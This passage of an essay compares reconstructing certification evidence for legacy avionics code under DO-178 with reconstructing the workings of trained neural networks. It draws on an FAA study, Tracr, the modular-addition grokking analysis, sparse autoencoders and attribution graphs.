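In ordinary development, people at each step assume their input is correct. A programmer trusts the low-level requirements, and a reviewer who finds a discrepancy between them and the code will change the code. This is reasonable because other reviewers have already compared those requirements with the layer above, and that layer with the one above it, up to the aircraft system requirements.

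An engineer who starts from the code has no such history to rely on. Romanski and colleagues point out that someone with only the source code of a mathematics library may not know whether its functions give the right answers or even, in some cases, which functions it contains. If the engineer then writes requirements that match the code exactly, they describe the code accurately, but they don't show that it does everything the aircraft needs or that what it does is right.

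Repeating the cycle at the next layer does not solve this problem, because a mistake in the code can carry through to every layer above it. Each review then compares two documents that contain the same mistake. As with the reviews that CAST worried about, only a source outside the code, such as an expert or a specification for a similar system, can expose the mistake.

Engineers can catch some errors without any such source, such as the missing pointer check, because the code contradicts itself or breaks a rule that holds for any program. They can't tell this way whether the thrust reverser code works the wrong way round, because both versions are valid code. How much a reconstruction can find therefore depends a lot on how many of the faults can be detected from the code alone, and the contractor's records, discussed below, give some indication.

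### How far apart the layers should be

The study forbids requirements that merely restate the code, a rule that answers one of CAST's objections. The rule is needed because an engineer can translate code into requirements line by line without understanding it, whereas a programmer writing code from a requirement must understand the requirement first, or the code will not comply.

Romanski and colleagues mention a buffer whose ten slots are numbered 0 to 9 and a loop that runs from 1 to 10. Suppose the loop is meant to clear the buffer before reuse. An engineer who restates the code will write that the function sets slots 1 to 10 to zero. A tester who works from that requirement will find zeros in those slots and pass the function, even though it has left old data in slot 0 and overwritten whatever comes after the buffer in memory. An engineer who has worked out the loop's purpose will write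 that the function sets every slot of the buffer to zero. The tester will then check slot 0 and find the error.

Tests based on requirements that restate the source code are just as poor at detecting missing or unintended functions. They can show only that the compiler and the computer did what the source code specified.

An upper layer shows understanding only if it differs substantially from the lower one. It might represent the function differently, for example as an equation instead of a loop, or it might add context or reasons. The study recommends that reviewers have a checklist item for whether the requirements reflect the intent of the code and are not too close to it.

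The opposite fault is too large a gap between levels, which Romanski and colleagues discuss mainly for high-level and low-level requirements. If a high-level requirement is very general and the low-level ones beneath it are very detailed, a reviewer cannot easily confirm that the detailed ones follow from it. The reviewer may also miss derived requirements, because it is hard to tell whether a detail follows from the high-level requirement or a programmer added it.

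The two faults often occur together. If the low-level requirements are close to the code, all the abstraction has to happen in the next step, so the gap above them becomes too wide. A team can add a layer in between to make each step easier to check, but the extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

Some teams seem to skip the middle layer. Of the 63 people who answered a survey question about this, 38 had written at least some of their high-level requirements directly from source code. Romanski and colleagues did not expect so many, because working out the external behaviour of software from its code is difficult and expensive.

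The study's rough test for the right distance between layers is whether a competent engineer could turn the upper layer back into an equivalent lower layer by making sound design decisions. The test works well for detecting requirements that are too vague, since nobody could write equivalent code from them. Requirements that merely restate the code pass it, because anybody can turn pseudocode back into code, so reviewers still have to spot them by judgement.

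People who explain neural networks could make the same two mistakes. An ordered list of a network's multiplications and additions is accurate but explains nothing, while "it finds runways" is too general for anyone to check against the weights. The first mistake is probably easier to spot in a network than in source code, because a list of a million multiplications is obviously useless, whereas a function restated in tidy English can look like a requirement.

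### The Ada run-time library on the Boeing 787

The study's main software example is the GNAT run-time library that the FAA accepted for the Boeing 787 at levels up to A. Verocel worked on a reduced version that supports only a subset of the Ada language, called a profile. According to AdaCore's *Support for Certified Systems*, language features that need run-time support usually also need their own certification material, so a smaller library means less to reconstruct. But a customer who uses a feature outside the profile has to deal with certifying it. AdaCore now also lets customers define their own profile and builds a library to fit it.

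The library is a general-purpose product, so it had no aircraft system requirements. Verocel based the high-level requirements on the *Ada 95 Reference Manual*, which defines the language, and AdaCore's description of the profile for level A and B applications. It reconstructed the software architecture and the low-level requirements from the source code. Verocel then wrote the tests from the requirements.

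This case suits the method because the language manual states what an Ada program must do whichever compiler translates it. Verocel therefore had a source of intended behaviour that did not come from the library's code. Few pieces of old avionics software have as good a source. But Verocel also used the code to write the requirements, and the profile came from the company that developed the library. Verocel could not deduce from the code how precise the results of the mathematical functions had to be.

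Verocel's design standard describes a bottom-up approach. Engineers first work out what each function does, then how functions combine into larger ones, and record this in one design component per source file and one per function. The requirements standard distinguishes two kinds of requirement. Development requirements state the expected behaviour, at either the high or the low level. Implementation requirements are very detailed low-level statements about the structure of the code, covering constraints, boundary conditions and robustness checks. Implementation requirements seem most at risk of restating the code.

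In the joint review that Verocel had promised, AdaCore's staff acted as subject matter experts, although Verocel's plans did not use that term. Verocel recorded the issues they raised as problem reports. Developers are the best people to ask what a piece of code is for, but they are less good at spotting their own misunderstandings. If AdaCore had misread a rule in the Ada manual, its reviewers might well have approved a requirement with the same error. Verocel's reviewers could check the requirement against the manual independently.

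Certifiers audited the project four times, and several designated engineering representatives approved it. In their retrospective study, Romanski and colleagues judged that the requirements were abstract enough. However, Verocel's review checklist had no item on abstraction. It used the normal DO-178B criteria, such as accuracy and lack of ambiguity, which a restatement of the code can easily satisfy. The judgment on abstraction is also Verocel's own, because Daniels, who carried out the validation, worked for the company's British arm. Verocel had also negotiated the right to sell the certification package.

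### The contractor's defect record

The study's best quantitative evidence comes from Verocel's own database of problem reports. Romanski and colleagues chose 13 completed projects in which Verocel had reconstructed the records for code that customers supplied. Verocel completed many more such projects over the 11 years, but the researchers wanted a diverse set and left out variants for the same customer.

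The 13 projects had about 251,000 effective lines of code in total, or a little over 19,000 per project. Effective lines exclude blank lines, comments and lines that contain only a bracket or a keyword, and three lines of assembly language count as one. About 61% of the code was at level A, 38% at level B and 1% at level C. The study's main text gives an average of 357,000 lines per project, which must be a mistake because it is more than the total for all 13.

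Verocel grades each problem from 1 to 4. It must fix level 1 problems, and should fix level 2 problems or justify leaving them. For example, it might leave a square root function that returns a wrong value for negative numbers if an analysis shows that the program never passes it one. Levels 3 and 4 cover faulty comments and untidy formatting. Romanski and colleagues counted only the 2,064 problems at levels 1 and 2, about half of all reports.

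| How engineers found the problem | All level 1 and 2 reports | Errors in source code |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, usually while writing the upper layer from the lower one | 1,108 | 849 |
| Review | 315 | 150 |
| Observation of a fault in a related component | 168 | 108 |
| Functional tests, including beta tests | 364 | 303 |
| Structural coverage analysis | 87 | 38 |
| System tests | 22 | 16 |
| Total | 2,064 | 1,464 |

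Engineers found 54% of the problems through analysis, and 71% of all the problems were errors in the source code. The customers already had this code running and debugged when Verocel received it. Romanski and colleagues conclude that engineers' judgement finds most of the errors, and that writing the requirements is the most productive part of the work.

The figures are evidence that writing requirements from code finds real faults, but they are weaker evidence that it finds more than testing does. Engineers did the analysis first, so the tests could find only what was left. The customers had also tested their code informally before sending it, which would have removed many of the faults that tests find easily. If Verocel had tested first, the split might have been quite different. However, the functional test category includes problems that engineers noticed while writing the tests, so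 some of those problems were also found by human judgement.

A separate Verocel project, on two programmable chips for the military, had a fault that ordinary running can miss. One chip was supposed to receive a data signal and then a second signal indicating that the data was ready. If both arrived together, it behaved as if they had arrived in the right order, and everything worked in the laboratory. Verocel's reviewers pointed out that temperature and small differences between components could shift the signals, and asked for a fixed time margin between the two. The customer was reluctant to change a working system, and Verocel had to refuse to support the certification audits until the problem was resolved.

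Engineers could also recognise the timing fault without knowing what the aircraft needed. The categories in the database give only a hint of how many of the 1,464 code errors were like that. Just 99 reports, or 5%, come under "modified functionality", meaning errors in the intended behaviour, and subject matter experts always checked those. Another 252 concerned requirements, including unclear or wrong ones that the customer had sent with the code. Some of the code errors may also have been departures from what the customer wanted. Still, it seems that a good programmer could have found most of what Verocel found from the code and its accompanying documents. If so, this benefit would be hard to reproduce with neural networks, because engineers know from long experience what sound code looks like and nobody has comparable experience of sound weights.

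### How far to trust the comparison with ordinary development

Verocel found about 8 serious problems per thousand lines. Romanski and colleagues compare this with figures for ordinary development from a 1997 book by Capers Jones. Jones estimated that American military software had about 77 defects of all kinds per thousand lines, counted throughout development. In a typical C program, about 13% of defects were in his two most severe classes. Multiplying these figures gives about 10 serious defects per thousand lines, slightly more than Verocel's 8.

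The two numbers are close, but they measure different things. Jones's 10 covers every serious defect from the first requirement onwards, including those that programmers removed before delivery, while Verocel's 8 covers only what was left in code that somebody had already debugged. The proportions of severe defects also differ. Half of Verocel's reports were in its top two severity levels, compared with 13% of Jones's defects. Verocel may have counted as serious many things that Jones would have called minor, or its customers' code may have been worse than average. The published totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

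Romanski and colleagues also report that the only errors found in these projects' software after delivery were a few minor ones that Verocel had documented and judged inconsequential. On Jones's figures, users of military software reported about one serious defect per thousand lines within a year of delivery, which would be roughly 250 defects for 251,000 lines. Even if Jones's estimate is several times too high for modern avionics, having no serious defects reported is impressive.

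It is less clear that reverse engineering produced this result. Nearly all of this software was at levels A and B, so it also went through requirements-based testing and structural coverage analysis, which most of the military software in Jones's data would not have had. A better comparison would be with level A and B projects that wrote their requirements first, but the study has no figures for those. It also omits how long the delivered software had been in service and how many aircraft carried it. Verocel's customers owned the code and might have corrected faults they found later without telling Verocel.

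The selection of projects is also a problem. All 13 had gained approval, 67% through a designated engineering representative acting for the FAA and 33% through the Department of Defense. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 13, so the study may have been counting something else.) The data would omit any project that a customer abandoned, or that Verocel gave up because the code was too unstable, though such projects would show most about when the method fails. The company that sold the service also kept the records, picked the projects and analysed the results. The counts in the charts add up, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked how it classified the reports.

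### The TÜBİTAK study

Romanski and colleagues found very little published research on reverse engineering for safety-critical software, so there is little to compare their numbers with. One independent source is the TÜBİTAK paper, *Adapting DO-178C Processes by Implementing a Reverse Engineering Technique*. In its method, planning is followed by a development stage and a correctness stage. The team applied the method to two third-party industrial libraries and produced plans, requirements, designs and test cases.

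The team reports that certification was 2.6 times faster. The conference slides for *Adapting DO-178C Processes by Implementing a Reverse Engineering Technique* compare the method with developing a certified project from scratch, which includes writing the code, so part of the saving comes from starting with a library that somebody else had already written. The slides also list completing the certification of an Embedded C++ library (Embedded C++ is a cut-down version of C++) as future work. If that was one of the two libraries, the team calculated its figure before certification was over, and a certifier's late objections can be expensive. The result is a reasonable indication that reconstruction can save time, but it doesn't measure whether the reconstructed requirements were right.

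The team also found that having many existing test results shortens the correctness stage. The people who wrote the old tests may have known what the software was for, in which case their expected results are a record of intent that doesn't depend on the code. But an engineer who knows which tests the code already passes may be tempted to write requirements to fit those tests.

The team planned to generate test cases automatically from the source code and the reconstructed requirements. A tool can safely use the code to choose inputs, for instance to reach every branch. But if it also takes the expected results from the code, the tests will pass even when the code is wrong. Tests generated this way from the faulty loop in the buffer example would check for zeros in slots 1 to 10 and pass.

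## Code that survives only as a binary, and the comparison with network weights

Verocel's engineers had source code to read. Sometimes a supplier has closed down or somebody has lost the archive, and a company has only the binary, the file of machine instructions and data that the aircraft's computer runs. Engineers can still work upwards from a binary, but they have to recover something like source code before they can start on requirements. People outside aviation reverse engineer binaries to find vulnerabilities, study malicious code and, as *Top-Level Goals in Reverse Engineering Executable Software* notes, connect new systems to legacy software that exists only in executable form.

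Researchers who study neural networks often describe their work as this kind of recovery, with a network's weights in place of the binary. The comparison is useful but limited, and knowing what an engineer can and can't recover from a binary alone helps show where its limits are.

### What compilation discards and keeps

A program runs the same way whatever the programmer called its variables, so a compiler normally drops the names. It also drops the comments, most of the declared types (whether a value is, say, a temperature or a list of waypoints) and the division into files and modules. It may copy a short function into every place that calls it, so that one function in the source becomes several fragments in the binary, and it may delete calculations whose results the program never uses.

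The binary keeps the operations, numerical constants, memory addresses, message text and most of the information about which functions call which. Some binaries also contain a table of function names for debugging, though companies often remove it before delivery.

Suppose the thrust reverser code behind HR1.7 survived only as a binary. An engineer would still find instructions that read address 2F33, isolate bit 7 and set an output. But the lost source file might have called that output REVERSE_INHIBITED, or had a comment explaining that zero means the wheels are off the ground. Either would have shown which of the four readings the programmer had in mind, which would have been a clue even though the programmer could have been mistaken about the aircraft.

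In some ways the binary is the better record, because it is the code that runs in flight. For example, the machine instructions show which of two conditions joined by a plus sign the computer evaluates first.

### Working back from machine code

Recovery starts with disassembly, which means translating the numbers in the file back into named instructions using the processor's manual. The translation isn't entirely mechanical because binaries mix instructions with data, and a disassembler that mistakes a table of constants for instructions will produce nonsense. It can avoid this by starting at the program's entry point and following every jump and call, but then it may miss code that the program reaches only through an address it computes while running.

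Engineers next find the functions by looking for the addresses that call instructions target and for the standard sequences that compilers put at the beginning and end of a function. They then work out what each memory location holds from how the instructions use it. A location that feeds a floating-point instruction holds a number with a fractional part, and one that the program uses as an address holds a pointer. Decompilers automate much of this and produce C-like code with invented names such as "var_12", which the engineer replaces as the purpose of each variable becomes clear.

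Recovering the architecture is harder, because the compiler has merged all the modules into one file. In *Reverse Architecting Software Binaries*, Gopan and Nelson (2024) describe a tool they developed for this under a programme on faster software certification funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The tool measures how strongly functions are related, using features such as the calls between them, similarities in their data access and names, and how close together they are in the file. It then groups related functions into components, and the components into larger ones. If a design document exists, a second tool matches the components to the modules in it, partly by comparing words in the document with text in the binary.

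Gopan and Nelson report high accuracy after tuning the method to one category of software, but their abstract gives no figures. Different categories needed different settings, and people also have to correct the results and name the components. The method depends to some extent on names and text that the compiler left behind, so I expect it to do worse on stripped avionics firmware.

### What DO-178 asks about object code

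Engineers can still test a program after its source code is lost, because they run requirements-based tests on the compiled program anyway. But an applicant with only a binary can't complete the reviews required from level C upwards, in which reviewers compare the source code with the low-level requirements.

DO-178 counts assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions, as source code. An applicant can therefore disassemble the binary, adopt the listing as the source and reconstruct requirements from it. The applicant can check the disassembly by reassembling the listing and comparing the result with the original binary, byte by byte.

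Even when the source is available, the standard requires level A applicants to find any object code the compiler has added that corresponds to nothing in the source, and to verify it separately. Applicants normally measure structural coverage, the extent to which their tests exercise the code, on the source, so the tests can achieve full coverage without exercising the added code. For example, if an Ada statement sets slot *i* to zero in the buffer with slots 0 to 9, the compiler normally inserts a check that *i* is between 0 and 9, with a branch to an error routine if it isn't. A single test with *i* equal to 3 exercises the whole statement but never takes the error branch. DO-178B put this requirement in its guidance on coverage, and DO-178C made it a separate objective.

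Applicants usually do the analysis by sampling. They compile a small example of each language construct their coding standard allows, using the same compiler and settings as the project, and look for instructions they can't match to the source. They then verify those instructions by test or analysis. Some compilers also insert code in place of a run-time library. Romanski and colleagues say somebody has to produce an intermediate representation of that code and reconstruct the evidence from it, so a project with complete source code may still have to work upwards from some of its object code.

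When an applicant adopts a disassembled listing as the source, every instruction traces to a line of "source", so the applicant appears to have no untraceable code. The bounds check is still there, but it is now ordinary code that needs its own low-level requirement, which moves the work from the object-code analysis to the reconstruction. The engineer who writes that requirement may not realise that a compiler inserted the check.

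### How often applicants start from machine code

Developing source code from machine code seems to be rare. In the FAA study's survey, six of 61 people said they had developed some of their source code this way, four of them up to half of it and two more than half. In another question, 91% said they had reverse engineered "from Source code or Object code", but that question did not separate the two.

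Romanski and colleagues assume that the six had probably converted libraries and code that communicates with hardware into assembly language, which they then treated as source. The survey question was too imprecise to confirm this. The survey also doesn't show what level the recovered code was at, or whether a certifier accepted it. Few respondents used tools that analyse object code, and the tools the researchers found on the web mostly served other purposes, such as locating the code that checks a licence key.

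There are good reasons to avoid working from the binary. Most software licences prohibit reverse engineering to discover the vendor's intellectual property, which could rule it out for a commercial component. It is also more work, because assembly language takes several lines to do what another language does in one.

*Reverse Engineering of DAL-A Certified Avionics* (Santamarta, 2022) analyses the architecture of a Collins Aerospace flight display certified at level A and describes vulnerabilities in it. Certified avionics can evidently be studied this way, but a security researcher can succeed by finding one flaw and can ignore code unrelated to it, whereas an applicant for certification has to account for all of the code.

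### Olah's comparison of weights with a binary

Chris Olah, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, compared neural networks to compiled programs in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022). He matches the weights to the binary and the architecture to the processor that runs it. Activations, the values the network computes as it runs, correspond to the program's memory. A single unit, or a direction that combines several units, corresponds to a variable.

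The comparison caught on. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, likens the field's work to turning a binary back into source.

Olah uses the comparison to explain how somebody could understand a network that has too many possible inputs to test. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. An ordinary program can also have too many inputs to test, but a programmer can read its code, which is a finite description of what happens on every input. The weights are also a finite description, so in principle somebody could read them too.

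He concludes that the central task is to find the variables. A reader can't interpret "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y are, or a weight without knowing what the activations it connects stand for. He considers this more basic than dividing the network into modules. A program whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be much harder to understand than even a program written as one giant function.

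Size doesn't worry him in principle, because operating systems are also very large and people often understand them eventually. The comparison is weaker support than it looks, because most people who understand an operating system learned it from source code and documentation. They can also know it well enough to modify it without being able to account for every instruction.

The aim also fits poorly with the certification rules. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, researchers hope to specify a network's computation completely, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode does. According to the FAA study, engineers must not offer pseudocode that closely follows the code as low-level requirements. A complete pseudocode account of a network would be a major achievement, but it would put the analysts roughly where Verocel was when it received a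 customer's source code.

### Where weights differ from a binary

A compiler translates a program that somebody wrote, and it translates the same construct in much the same way each time. Decompilers rely on this regularity, as do applicants who sample constructs for the level A analysis. An engineer who has recovered source from a binary can compile it again with the same compiler and settings. If the two binaries match, the recovered source is equivalent to the lost one, even if the variable names differ. Training need not start from a written program, so an analyst studying a network has no original to match. Even if someone wrote a correct program for what the network does and compiled it into weights, those weights would almost certainly differ from the trained ones.

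A processor's manual defines every instruction, and a network's arithmetic is just as well defined, but neither definition covers what a particular variable is for. Olah is right that both analysts have to work this out, but the engineer with the binary has more help. Instructions differ in ways that show what kind of data a location holds, and some calls pass values to an operating system whose documentation defines them. In a network, nearly every value is a number that goes into a weighted sum. The analyst knows what the inputs and outputs mean, and Olah notes that for some very simple networks this is enough to describe all the operations. In other networks, the values between them have no documented meaning.

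The word "feature" has no settled definition. Olah considers defining a feature as a human-readable property of the input that the network encodes as a direction, but dislikes that this excludes properties people don't understand. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations divide, though he admits this is fuzzy. In source code, by contrast, declarations determine what counts as a variable.

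The most serious difference is in how networks store features. Programs usually keep one thing in each byte or group of bytes, partly because processors work on bytes. Olah argues that something similar happens in networks, where the simple function applied at each unit makes features tend to line up with units. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network approximately represents more features than it has dimensions, or separate numbers, to store them in.

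A layer with two units can hold three features this way if each feature has a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. A later unit reads a feature by measuring how far the layer's state extends in that feature's direction and treating negative results as zero. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, each with strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. The scheme works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

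Compilers also reuse storage, using one register (a small storage slot inside the processor) for several variables at different times. The register holds one exact value at a time, so an engineer can work out which variable it holds at any instruction. In a neural network with superposition, the same units hold several approximate values at once, and the analyst must separate them.

### Networks compiled from a written program

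Researchers can make the comparison hold by building the network from a program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters. Each position in the sequence has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, and the other layers work on each position separately.

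Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to a transformer's attention and MLP layers. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, translates each operation into a block of weights, and assigns the blocks to layers. One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the sequence x, a, c, x, it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network uses 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer. Two of its four layers do nothing, because the architecture has to alternate between attention and MLP layers.

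Tracr also adds computations that the programmer didn't write. A program that sorts numbers needs to count, for each token, the number *w* of tokens that satisfy a condition. Tracr builds an attention layer that spreads its attention equally over those *w* tokens and an extra token at the start of the sequence. The layer collects a 1 from the extra token and 0 from the rest, so it outputs 1/(1 + *w*). The next layer takes the reciprocal and subtracts 1, which gives *w*. A reader of the weights would find two reciprocals that appear nowhere in the RASP program. They are the counterpart of the compiler's bounds check, and they are easy to explain only because Tracr's developers documented them.

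Lindner and colleagues then made the networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained a single matrix that projects the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and left all other weights unchanged. Training penalised wrong outputs and, with equal weight, any difference between each layer's output and the original network's. The second penalty was meant to keep the computation the same.

The network that calculates fractions still worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. In an eight-dimensional version, the matrix dropped the encodings of tokens other than "x", which the task doesn't need, and mostly kept separate dimensions for the important variables. It packed the position encodings into overlapping directions. Only one position encoding is active at a time, which is when superposition causes the least interference.

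After compression, the sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's, even though the researchers had trained only one matrix and had penalised this kind of change. The average cosine similarity between the outputs, where 1 means they point in the same direction, stayed around 0.8. The original network stored each token's target position as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the right place, while the compressed one seems to have stored it as a single number. If a company had filed the RASP program as the design, the compressed network would pass its tests, but the document would be wrong about how it worked.

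Lindner and colleagues mention that Conmy and colleagues successfully used compiled networks in 2023 to evaluate a method that finds circuits automatically. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) addresses the reverse problem of recovering a program from compiled weights. Success on compiled networks is limited evidence, because every variable has its own dimensions and an analyst can almost read the answer off the activations. RASP also can't express the graded probabilities that language models produce. Lindner and colleagues therefore call these tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

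That limits how far compiled networks could be used to make the case for viability that CAST wanted from applicants. A convincing trial would need networks whose features overlap as they do in trained networks but whose design is known for certain. Compression produces the overlap, but in the sorting network it also made the known design an unreliable description of the network.

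## Reconstructing how a trained network works

Tracr compiles written programs into networks, so an analyst can compare a recovered design with the original program. Ordinary trained networks have no such program, so researchers have to work out the design from the weights. It is reasonable to measure their progress against the steps that avionics engineers follow with old code. The engineers freeze the code, describe its parts, link the parts to behaviour, test the links, and then repeat the work one level up. Researchers have taken at least one very small network through all of these steps. For large language models, they have some method for each step, but the resulting descriptions leave out much of what the model computes.

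### A network that adds on a dial

Modular addition is addition on a dial. If the dial has 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, then 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task and then worked out how it computes the answer.

The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP units. It receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it did badly on the test pairs for about 10,000 passes through the data. Then its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

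The trained network turns each number into an angle. Choose a whole number *k* and let *w* = 2π*k*/113, so that *a* becomes the angle *wa*, and adding two numbers means adding two angles. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and combines two of them with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

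It then scores each candidate answer *c* with a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For each candidate *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as output weights and compute the last step as a weighted sum. The result is 1, the largest value a cosine can have, when *c* is the right answer, and less than 1 for every other candidate.

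With a single value of *k*, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the five cosines. If all five count equally, the right answer to 100 + 50 scores 5. The neighbouring answer, 38, scores about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, score about 2.6.

Some of the evidence for this account comes from the weights. The weights from the 512 units to the 113 answers consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is under 0.55% of their total size. Nanda and colleagues measured the units' output along each of the ten directions for every pair of inputs. The formulas cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) account for 93% to 98% of the variation, so the network has computed these values by the point where the third identity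 applies.

The researchers also altered the network to see whether it depended on these parts. They found 433 units whose activity closely follows a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and replaced each unit's output with the value of its formula. The network's error score rose by 3% and its accuracy did not change. Keeping only the ten directions in the units' output halved the error score. Removing only those directions raised the error score to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

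### The same finding as requirements

An avionics team could write this up as a reconstructed design, with each statement linked to the weights beneath it.

| Layer | Statement | Link to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | For *a* and *b* from 0 to 112, the highest score shall go to the remainder when 113 divides *a* + *b* | All of them; anyone can run all 12,769 pairs |
| Low-level requirement 1 | Represent each input number *n* as cos(*wn*) and sin(*wn*) at the five frequencies | The input table, which has significant content at six frequencies |
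| Low-level requirement 2 | Compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) from these values | The attention heads and the MLP units, 433 of which follow a one-frequency formula |
| Low-level requirement 3 | Score each candidate *c* by the sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five frequencies | The output weights, through ten directions |

The low-level requirements pass both of the FAA study's tests for distance between layers. They don't restate the code, because they replace more than 200,000 weights with three statements, and a competent programmer could write an equivalent program from them. They also describe how the network does the task, which nobody could learn from the high-level requirement.

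A careful reviewer would still ask why the input table contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use, and why 79 of the units don't closely follow a one-frequency formula. On a certification project, someone would raise a problem report about each. The reviewer would also notice that the paper misprints the first identity when introducing it, but prints it correctly later. Anyone who knows trigonometry can catch the misprint without looking at the weights, because the identity can be checked independently of the network.

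Several things made such a full account possible. The researchers chose the task before training, so they did not have to infer the high-level requirement from the weights. The input space was small enough to check completely. The network performed only one task, so the researchers never had to separate its circuit from others in the same weights. They also trained it with weight decay, which penalises large weights and removed most of the answers it had memorised earlier. The network learned a method that mathematicians already understood. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say that applying it to larger models would need automation.

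The training history also shows why the network has to be frozen. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network moved from memorised answers to the trigonometric method, while its error stayed flat on both the training pairs and the remaining pairs. Two snapshots from that period would look the same on those scores but need different design descriptions.

An analyst also can't assume that another network uses the same design. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can solve modular addition by an algorithm that doesn't use these identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities in a very different kind of network, one that generates images of the answer.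 A known design is therefore a good first guess for a new network, but the analyst still has to check it against the weights. The guess only helps with modular addition, because Fourier analysis (splitting a signal into waves) is specific to that task, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out.

### Finding the parts of a large model

A language model does thousands of tasks with the same weights, and its units usually respond to several unrelated things. An analyst therefore has to construct the model's parts before studying them, whereas an engineer who opens a source file can see where each function begins and ends.

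The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the large model's internal values. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) gives the standard definition. Let *x* be the list of values at one place in the model. The autoencoder computes a much longer list *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

*f* = σ(*x*W<sub>e</sub> + b<sub>e</sub>)

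*x̂* = *f*W<sub>d</sub> + b<sub>d</sub>

The function σ sets most entries of *f* to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*, usually with a penalty on the size of *f* so that few entries are active at once. Each entry of *f* is a feature, and researchers call the full set of features a dictionary. One set of weights determines what activates a feature, and the other determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

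The list of parts therefore depends on the tool as well as on the model. For *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic wrote twelve prompts that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They looked for a feature that was active on all twelve but found only features that covered some of them, and these became narrower as the dictionary grew. To baseline a description of this model, a team would have to put the dictionary under configuration control along with the weights, because a new dictionary would produce a different list of parts.

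### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A dictionary for one place in the model doesn't explain how features there lead to features further on. To study these connections, Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features read the model's internal values at one layer and predict the outputs of the MLP units in that layer and all later ones. They can then replace the MLP units with the transcoder and run the result as a "replacement model".

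The replacement is only partly accurate. With 10 million features, it chose the same next token as an 18-layer research model on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original got wrong and those on which it was at least 80% confident, which left the less obvious cases. The test is also severe because an error at any layer can make the final answer wrong. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token, and the normalised error in reconstructing the original MLP outputs was about 22%.

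To study one prompt, researchers build a local version of the replacement model. They calculate the transcoder's error on that prompt and add it back as "error nodes". They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each position takes information from. The local version matches the original's output exactly, but only because the error was added back. An error node is like a low-level requirement to do whatever the old code did at that point.

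The result is an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are active features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs. The value of a link between two features is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between them, and the links into a feature add up to its total input. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "Texas" feature, it adds 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

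Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin. The graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to activate features that promote the word "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin works alongside this two-step route.

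The researchers made this diagram by grouping related features by hand into what they call supernodes, such as one for everything to do with Texas. In avionics terms, they moved up a layer, but without a counterpart to the rule that every low-level item must trace upwards. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but dull, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem. An avionics reviewer would want those features included. The grouping also depends on the analyst's judgement, since no automatic method the researchers tried produced all the groups they needed.

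### Testing the graph against the original model

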